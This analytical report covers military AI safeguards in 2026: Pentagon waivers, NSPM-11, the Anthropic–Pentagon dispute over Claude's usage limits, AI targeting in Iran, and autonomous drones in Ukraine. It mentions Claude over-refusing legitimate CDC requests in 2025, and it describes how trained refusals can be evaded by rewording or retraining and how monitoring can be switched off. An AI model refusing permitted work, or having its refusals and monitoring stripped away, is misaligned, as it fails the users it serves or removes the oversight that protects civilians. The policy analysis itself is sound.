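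NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review of the directive every year after that. The update must be consistent with the rest of the memorandum, which demands speed but also calls for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable AI. The memorandum does not mention the waiver, so Hegseth could keep, widen or narrow it and still comply.

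NSPM-11 gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Oddly, the new rules on autonomous weapons were therefore due about a month before the test methods that would help to enforce them.

As of early December, there is no reliable public report that the revised directive has been issued. The Pentagon may have issued it quietly or may be late. The 2023 version is the latest available to the public, and nobody outside the government can say whether a new version would change the waiver.

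Other plans for autonomous weapons have moved ahead. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a schedule of 30 November for a new headquarters that will bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and start the command's initial operations by 1 October. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation the planners want, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing or senior review.

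### Fewer people to do the testing

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Under the directive, it sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met them. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

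A budget request is only a proposal, and Congress may restore the money. If it doesn't, the cut could weaken the testing rules without anyone having to waive them, because fewer people would be available to notice a poor test. Unlike a waiver, a smaller budget would not trigger a notice to the defence committees.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog on weapons and other projects that use AI. Officials told the watchdog that these projects did not always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines closely. The guidelines cover much more than autonomous weapons, so this does not mean that any weapon skipped senior review. But it suggests that studying only formal waivers would miss some of the ways in which protections weaken.

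### Does delay cost more lives than haste?

The administration argues that slow approval is dangerous. According to the White House memorandum, AI can protect American troops and reduce harm to civilians by making strikes more precise, so both go without those benefits while a useful system waits for approval. In the memorandum, the administration also accuses rivals of fielding autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". If a rival's weapons react faster, American forces could lose a battle while their own weapons are still under review.

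Autonomy's usefulness against jamming supports this case. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, a drone that needs human approval for each attack cannot attack. A drone that can complete an attack without its operator would still work.

An example with invented figures shows when haste is worthwhile. Suppose a new weapon would save two lives a month, its review takes six months, and the war will last another 24. The weapon has a one-in-four chance of a hidden defect that would kill four people a month, and only the review would find and fix it. Without the review, the defect would therefore kill an average of one person a month.

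| Choice | Lives lost by waiting | Expected deaths from the defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review first, then field | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Field now and never review | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Field now and finish the review in six months | 0 | 6 | 6 |

With these figures, the administration is right that waiting leads to more deaths. A waiver is the best choice if the review still takes place and the worst if it replaces the review, and the current clause allows either. An end date, or a requirement to complete the review after fielding, would keep most of the speed and remove much of the risk.

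The answer also depends on how long the war lasts. If the war ends within a year, skipping the review altogether is better than waiting for it, so officials who expect a short war will tend to see the review as unnecessary. The example assumes that nobody notices the defect in use, though troops might well notice it.

Another difficulty is that nobody knows the one-in-four figure in advance. The Pentagon would estimate it through testing. An official who waives both the tests and the review has little evidence for judging p, the chance that the danger is real, and must weigh that danger against a commander's urgent request.

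A week after Trump signed NSPM-11, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict American access to their bases and airspace. Gallego also thought an enemy might cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had rushed into service.

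Much of Gallego's argument is military, like McChrystal's case for restraint in Afghanistan. If the United States loses an air base in an accident, part of the harm, H, falls on the force that wanted the weapon quickly. The sabotage he describes would also raise p, because a defect is more likely to cause an accident if an enemy is trying to trigger it. He offered no estimate of either risk, and asked whether the Pentagon had made one. He asked for answers by 26 June and told NOTUS the following week that he had not received a reply.

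Other critics focus on rights and accountability. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service" to constitutional protections. Nguyen and Horowitz, in their assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, consider a memorandum that places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. This makes it clear who is responsible after a mistake, but it also lets the people who want a weapon decide whether it is ready.

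Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, is less worried than Gallego about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but less incentive when the likely victims are civilians. The Patriot shootdowns also show that known faults can go unfixed even when they endanger friendly pilots. Horowitz also wants Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law.

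### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June, five days after NSPM-11. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft does not oppose autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

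The bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement. That would put the review beyond the reach of a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements, and the annual rewriting of the directive could no longer abolish it. It would also spell out what human judgment requires of a weapon:

- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and to intervene or end an attack.
- A fail-safe must let people take manual control.
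- The weapon must give its controllers adequate monitoring data.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The last requirement would address a problem reported from Gaza, where senior commanders could not tell whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. Manual control is harder to provide in weapons meant to work when the enemy has jammed their radio links. Designers might have to make such a weapon abandon its attack when it loses contact, which would remove one of the main reasons for building it.

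The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a faulty protection before anyone dies. With such a record, someone with the authority to act might have learned of the loose safety pins on Forrestal. But the record would need honest reports, and crews may be reluctant to report their own shortcuts.

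The strictest provision forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, with no exception for urgent need. The case for such an exception is unusually weak, because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and the United States already has a procedure for the President to order a launch quickly.

The ban covers the decision itself but not everything that leads up to it. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have banned AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left that out. A President could still act on a false warning from an AI system, much as the captain of the Vincennes acted on false reports from the crew.

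None of this had become law by the autumn. Senate Democrats had drafted most of the AI limits, but in mid-July they delayed them by blocking the Senate version of the defence bill in protest at the war with Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification law, which Republican leaders in the Senate said they lacked the votes to pass.

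*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft on 15 October, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a version. It is unclear whether it has since. Until a bill becomes law, the Pentagon can change or abolish senior review on its own authority, provided it tells Congress within 30 days.

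## Company limits on AI models and the 2026 Iran campaign

The Pentagon can waive its own senior review but not a limit in a supplier's contract. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to drop two such limits on its model, Claude. On 27 February Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security. The next day the United States began bombing Iran, and the American command in charge used Claude to help choose targets.

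### What a usage limit can stop

In most of the earlier cases, the military that bypassed a protection also owned it. Usage limits on an AI model belong to the company that supplies it, so a commander who wants to override them must persuade the company to lift them, switch to another supplier or force the company to give way.

The limits on Claude were weak in another respect. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection. Training makes the model refuse some requests. Monitoring software can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, it only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy is purely a contract term. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot read the military's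 requests.

The two disputed limits therefore worked more like a rule of engagement than like the cam on a naval gun. If an officer had made a forbidden request, Claude might have refused because of its training, but the contract could not have stopped it from answering.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can also refuse legitimate ones, just as a safety interlock can trip when there is no hazard. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government so that the agency could do its work.

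Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on a military system. It can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. If Claude suddenly refused an order in battle, the cause would have been in the model since its delivery. Testing might have revealed the problem, though nobody can test every possible request.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth's AI strategy required an "any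 lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each refusal. He acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but said that today's models were not reliable enough to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

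On surveillance, he objected to the state of the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law gives little protection if the law does not yet address what AI makes possible. Better models would eventually remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

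"Any lawful use" is also a loose standard for weapons. The senior review requirement in Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not statute, so a weapon that skipped review could still be lawful.

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026). If so, the limits were barely restricting the military at the time, and Amodei likewise said they had not slowed its adoption of Claude. The two sides were mainly arguing about who would decide in a future emergency.

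### Ninety seconds to stop a missile

In December 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Amodei whether the ban on autonomous weapons would get in the way if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help stop them.

The two sides disagree about Anthropic's answer. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call in real time to get an exception. Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

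Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic might have offered a standing exception for missile defence and a phone call for unlisted emergencies, though this is a guess. Amodei told Hegseth on 24 February that Claude could automate missile defence, so they no longer disagreed about that use when the Pentagon set its deadline.

The Pentagon's argument does not depend on what Amodei said in December. Michael later described a scenario with only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to SecurityWeek. A human operator might be unable to pick out the target by eye, and an automatic shot in space would put few people at risk. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones to protect sleeping soldiers. In these cases, M (the harm from stopping) in the earlier sum is very large, and H (the harm from a mistake) is small.

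A contract can make an exception for missiles, but its drafters may not foresee the next emergency. "You can’t lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. Commanders, unlike a company's executives, answer to an elected president. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The fear had a practical basis, because Claude was then one of very few models available for classified work. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael recounts how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they could lose access.

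Anthropic's best reply concerns p, the chance that the danger is real. A lawful order does not make an unreliable model reliable, and the model's developer knows much about how it fails. Michael's two examples are also the easiest cases for autonomy, because both weapons defend against objects rather than people. The military already exempts many such defences from senior review. A weapon that searches for people on the ground could kill the wrong ones, and the example of a missile in space is weak evidence about whether Claude could do that job.

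If Anthropic did propose a telephone call, Michael was right to reject it, because nobody should have to seek a supplier's approval with 90 seconds left. But an exception agreed in advance removes the need for a call, just as a battle short removes the need to find a copper bar during an attack, and it leaves the limit in place for everything else. The Pentagon's remaining objection, about emergencies nobody has foreseen, is serious, but it would apply equally to the Pentagon's own written rules.

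### From ultimatum to designation

Relations worsened after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military partly through Palantir, a data-analysis company. When an Anthropic employee asked Palantir how Claude had been used in the raid, a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concern, and Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

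On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier to protect its systems from sabotage or interference. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

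Anthropic did not concede. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal papers followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

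That email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage American forces. The designation looks more like an attempt to pressure a difficult supplier, although a negotiator who distrusts a company can still want a contract that would limit the risk.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

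| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It cannot alter or shut down a deployed model | It builds in restrictions, which have blocked government tasks |
| Anthropic's question about a military operation | The company did nothing to stop the use | It left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform |
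| Reason for the exclusion | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |

The rulings differ partly because of how the laws are worded, but the judges also interpreted the same events differently. The appeals court's best point is that a supplier can affect a military operation without a remote switch, because its training choices shape how the model behaves wherever it is used. The California court's best point is that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the May hearing, an appeals judge also called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Excluding Claude for being unpredictable could justify excluding its replacements on the same grounds.

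Neither court disputed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also accepted this, and Amodei had offered to help the military move to another provider. The Pentagon could have ended its contracts without the designation. Both laws allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the California court found no record of which ones the Pentagon had considered.

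The war influenced the appeals court's earlier decision, on 8 April, not to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". That reasoning gives a government more freedom to punish a supplier for refusing in wartime, when the supplier's limits are most likely to matter.

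On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records point to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The California ruling went against the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

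### What other companies accepted

By late February, officials said that OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted it for classified systems. The three companies did not respond to the Washington Post's requests for comment.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement the day Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. He had just lost the Pentagon's business to a rival, so there is reason for some caution about his judgement. A technical safeguard that can block requests and that the military cannot remove might restrain users more than Anthropic's contract could.

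On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the companies with classified deals.

Having eight suppliers addresses the Pentagon's fear of depending on one company, but it also weakens any single company's limits. Anthropic's refusal could have denied the military a capability when Claude had almost no competitors on classified networks, but now if one supplier refuses, the work mostly goes to another. A limit that every supplier shared would be harder to avoid, but only legislation would bind them all, because each company has a strong commercial reason not to insist on a limit and can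 expect the treatment Anthropic received if it does.

### No off switch for suppliers

The memorandum NSPM-11, which Trump signed in June, adopts the Pentagon's position and applies it to the whole national security establishment. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Suppliers also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

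The reasoning resembles the case for a battle short. The clause also has a security benefit, because if a supplier could switch off a system remotely, an enemy who hacked the supplier might be able to do the same.

The clause is dangerous because a supplier may have a good reason to intervene. If a developer discovers that a deployed model sometimes invents coordinates, the clause lets it warn the military but not withdraw the model on its own authority, and the White House memorandum sets no deadline for the government to respond. A better rule would require suppliers to report dangerous defects immediately and commanders to respond within a fixed time.

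The clause bans a power that Anthropic did not have over Claude on classified systems. It matters more for models that run on a supplier's own computers. It is unclear whether the clause also bans usage limits. Its ban on a capability to "prevent use of" a system might cover a trained refusal, but it less clearly covers a contract term that the supplier cannot enforce.

The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Waivers of senior review for autonomous weapons, by contrast, need not expire.

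### How the military used Claude against Iran

Claude was still in service when the campaign began because of the phase-out period. US Central Command used it through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry write that this was more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They cite Pentagon data for a total of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day.

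A pace of a thousand targets a day does not by itself prove that officers approved targets carelessly. It works out to one target every 86 seconds, but several teams can work at once. Seven people could check all thousand in an eight-hour shift if they spent three minutes on each, though spending an hour on each would take 125 people. Officers may also have studied many of the targets long before the war, in which case the software would mainly have put them in order.

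Fox News reported that the American military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. If humans did, the campaign did not break Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei had listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. The ban allowed Claude to help select a thousand targets in a day, provided people decided whether to attack them.

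### Rules of engagement and civilian protection

Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" in March. He had used similar words in a September 2025 speech to senior officers, when he spoke of untying the hands of American troops. Both times he set a tone but did not identify the rules that changed. The Stark and Ganjgal cases suggest that tone can still matter.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to question strikes. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The following month, news organisations reported plans to close the offices that the previous administration had built up to reduce civilian harm. The offices' work included helping commanders learn where civilians were and why earlier strikes had gone wrong. Cutting such staff makes mistakes harder to catch, even if the rules stay the same.

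### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed scores of people, many of them children. News reports in March said a preliminary American military inquiry had attributed the strike to US forces. According to those reports, officers had relied on outdated intelligence that showed the school as part of a neighbouring military base. This is the leading explanation, but the inquiry's findings could change.

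It is well established that Central Command used Claude and Maven to produce targets during the campaign, but this does not show that either one proposed the school. Critics who blame AI for the strike rely largely on the timing and pace. If the reported explanation is right, the error began in an old record and could have happened without AI.

AI could still have contributed. Software that draws on an outdated record will repeat the mistake and may make it look freshly checked. When targets arrive quickly, there can also be less time to compare each one with a recent photograph. To determine whether AI played a part, investigators would need to know which system or person nominated the building, when anyone had last looked at it, and how long the final check took. The Senate committee has proposed keeping records of target data and logic, which would preserve some of that evidence.

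### Approval without verification

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning identifies a weakness in the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions, because a person can approve a target without the time or independent information to discover that it is a school. The witnesses were judging a risk, and their testimony does not show that AI caused the Minab strike.

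Kane and Chaudhry explain that AI may make this worse because a model's fluent recommendations and precise coordinates can lead operators to trust it too much. They cite tests in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those tests date from 2025 and did not involve military targeting, so they are a poor guide to how often Claude was wrong in Iran. Kane and Chaudhry also see the opposite danger, that operators who do not know how a model fails will stop trusting it and bypass it, much like Ye's plant operators.

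Better testing would help with both problems, but someone must also check the underlying intelligence. If a database lists a school as a military building, a perfectly reliable model may still recommend attacking it. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons does not protect against that mistake, because it requires a person to take part in the decision but not to have up-to-date information about the target.

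## Would limits on military AI be switched off when the stakes peak?

During a war, a government could remove the requirement for human approval from a military AI system. It could also skip tests, let the software act on weaker evidence, use a model that refuses fewer requests, or stop monitoring the results. Each of these limits guards against a different failure, and some are much harder to restore than others.

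### What an override could remove

The last column of this table is a judgement based on how each limit works.

| Limit | Failure it guards against | How quickly can people restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | An attack on a target that a person would have recognised as wrong | At once if the weapon is in contact, but not if it is already flying without a link |
| Confidence threshold | An attack on a doubtful match | In seconds, for weapons still in contact |
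| Testing | A fault that appears only in unfamiliar conditions | In weeks or months |
| Trained refusals | Help with an unlawful or reckless request | Quickly if the force kept the original model, otherwise only by retraining |
| Monitoring | A fault or misuse that nobody notices | Quickly, but the missing records are gone for good |

A confidence threshold is the easiest limit to change, because it is a single number. Image-recognition software scores how closely each object resembles a target, and the weapon attacks only objects that score above the threshold. In a hypothetical example, a drone searches an area containing 10 military trucks and 90 civilian ones. With a strict threshold, it attacks six military trucks and one civilian truck. With a looser threshold, it attacks nine of each. That is three more military trucks and eight more civilian ones, and the share of mistaken attacks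 rises from one in seven to one in two.

Skipped testing takes the longest to make up for. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) explain that AI models are brittle, meaning their performance can fall sharply in conditions outside their training data, sometimes because of differences that seem irrelevant to a person. Varied training does not fully solve this. If developers train a weapon on many landscapes but tune and check it only in temperate Europe, it may perform poorly in the tropics. A force that skips tests will discover such faults in combat or not notice them at all.

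Trained refusals are part of the model, so no simple switch turns them off. Users can sometimes get around them by rewording a request, and anyone who holds a full copy of a model may be able to retrain it to refuse less. A military force would have to find and replace every altered copy to restore the refusals.

Switching off monitoring is especially risky because it hides the effects of the other overrides. If nobody records what a system attacks, nobody can tell whether a looser threshold is killing more civilians.

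### Jamming and the pilot's link

Jamming in Ukraine has made it harder to keep human approval for drone strikes. Many attack drones send video to a pilot by radio and receive commands back. A jammer drowns out the signal with noise, and most drones then crash or drift off course. Human control is also labor-intensive. CSIS reports that a typical strike mission needs three to six people to get one drone to its target. Pilots have also become prime targets, according to the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). All this raises M, the harm from stopping in the earlier sum, because a rule that requires a human pilot can lead to lost drones, missed targets and pilots' deaths.

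One solution to jamming is to automate only the last stretch of the flight. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and the drone locks on and finishes the attack even if it loses the link. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, the Norwegian journalist Valle (2026) attributes the technique's spread to jamming. Ukraine's government reports that successful AI-guided strikes increased tenfold within the year, and maintains that a human still decides on each strike.

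*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes how officials tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and officials recommended their modules for purchase.

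That is a modest standard, since a module that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. The ministry's description mentions no civilian vehicles, so the test seems to have measured aim more than recognition. Recognition matters less while a pilot chooses the target. But the last 500 metres take 20 seconds at 90 kilometres an hour, and if the link has failed, the pilot cannot call off the attack when a civilian car pulls alongside.

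A fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming without reducing the pilot's role. The drone unreels the thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Fibre-optic drones make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

| Control method | Who chooses the exact target? | Effect of jamming the radio |
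|---|---|---|
| Radio only | Pilot | Usually stops the attack |
| Radio, with an automatic last stretch | Pilot | Prevents the pilot from cancelling once the drone has locked on |
| Fibre-optic cable | Pilot | None |
| Full autonomy | Software | None |

Radio jamming affects neither fully autonomous drones nor drones piloted through a cable, so it does not by itself force an army to give up human pilots. But a cable has a fixed length, can snag or break, and does not reduce the number of pilots an army needs. The pressure for full autonomy is therefore strongest for long-range attacks and for armies short of pilots.

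### Drones that choose their own targets

Russia appears to have gone further than Ukraine in doing without drone pilots. It deployed an attack drone called the V2U in February 2025, according to Tan. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted drones found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but none of the parts an operator would need to control them. Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

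CSIS was more cautious in its paper on defining autonomy, writing that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia had come closest. The two judgements are compatible because a drone that selects and attacks targets on its own meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, even if people still plan much of its mission.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, operators had programmed it to fly to that station and choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks. The main evidence, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), is that the drone flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals, and that the Molniyas investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. An unencrypted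 computer also held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which targets the drone could recognise. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

Most of this evidence comes from officials of a country at war with Russia. But reporters photographed the computers from two similar drones, and Nvidia, which made the computers, confirmed what they were.

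The deaths are weaker evidence about machine judgement than the headlines suggested. The drone hit a wall while trying to fly round a building, and nothing suggests that it mistook people for propane tanks. A human pilot might have avoided the wall and blown up the petrol station. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones at military recruitment centres and at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. If so, people had already abandoned the most important protection, the rule against attacking civilian objects, before launch.

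### Ukraine's rule and its exceptions

Ukraine may have used fully autonomous drones against soldiers two years earlier. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, described a trial of ten quadcopters, which Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. The drones flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked whatever they detected in a set area. Operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent later found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* points out that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence.

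The ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. But the same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how widely the ban applies. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. He expects weapons that attack independently to be the next stage of the war, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*.

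Ukraine is a demanding test of whether limits on military AI survive, because Russia's invasion threatens its existence. Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026) reports that after more than four years of full-scale war, Ukrainian soldiers still say that people decide whether to attack. The general rule has held so far, but the government has made exceptions for experiments, and a successful experiment could become normal practice.

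### Why commanders would drop the limits

Even where the link works, haste can turn human approval into a formality, as it reportedly did in Gaza. Soldiers are often tired, stressed and in a hurry. People trust machines more in those conditions, according to Laurent Gisel, a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, who was interviewed for *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026).

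People also tend to face more blame for holding back than for acting. After a successful enemy attack, an inquiry can easily identify the officer who withheld approval or insisted on another test, but when an AI system kills civilians, the commander, the developer and the data suppliers can each blame the others. The attack on the Stark ended two officers' careers, while the Pentagon punished nobody after the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

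Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is an illusion, because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine. He also expects any country under existential threat to "use whatever means possible".

Competition between countries adds to the pressure. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that races lead developers to deploy systems before adequate safety testing. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine, so for the United States "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". But CSIS proposes that American forces gain experience in training and exercises, which would not require dropping any limit in combat. When a rival is making progress, starting tests early is a better response than skipping them.

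Ukraine has moved some testing into combat. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes an interceptor drone that developers validated against Shahed attack drones, under real jamming, instead of on a test range. That is a reasonable shortcut when the targets have nobody aboard, but with a weapon used against vehicles or soldiers, it would expose nearby civilians to faults that a range might have revealed.

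### Why some limits would hold

Commanders distrust weapons they cannot predict, partly because their own troops are often close to the target. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) gives the risk of friendly fire and civilian harm as a reason the Terminator trial was a one-off. It also cites a Ukrainian commander whose pilots use only semi-autonomous drones.

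Armies do not always use all the autonomy they have. Tan's example is the Altius, an American attack drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023 the chief executive of its maker, Anduril, said an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. This supports the view that limits can last, but it is weak evidence about what a losing army would do.

Human approval can also make an attack more effective. A pilot who is still watching can ignore a decoy, notice that another drone has already destroyed the target, or switch to a more valuable one. Commanders also need monitoring to know which targets remain. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 accordingly calls for controllability, which CSIS describes as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action.

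Allies are another reason for restraint. Ukraine depends on foreign weapons and money, and it could lose some of that support if one of its autonomous drones killed a crowd of civilians. Russia relies much less on governments that would object, which may be part of why it has gone further.

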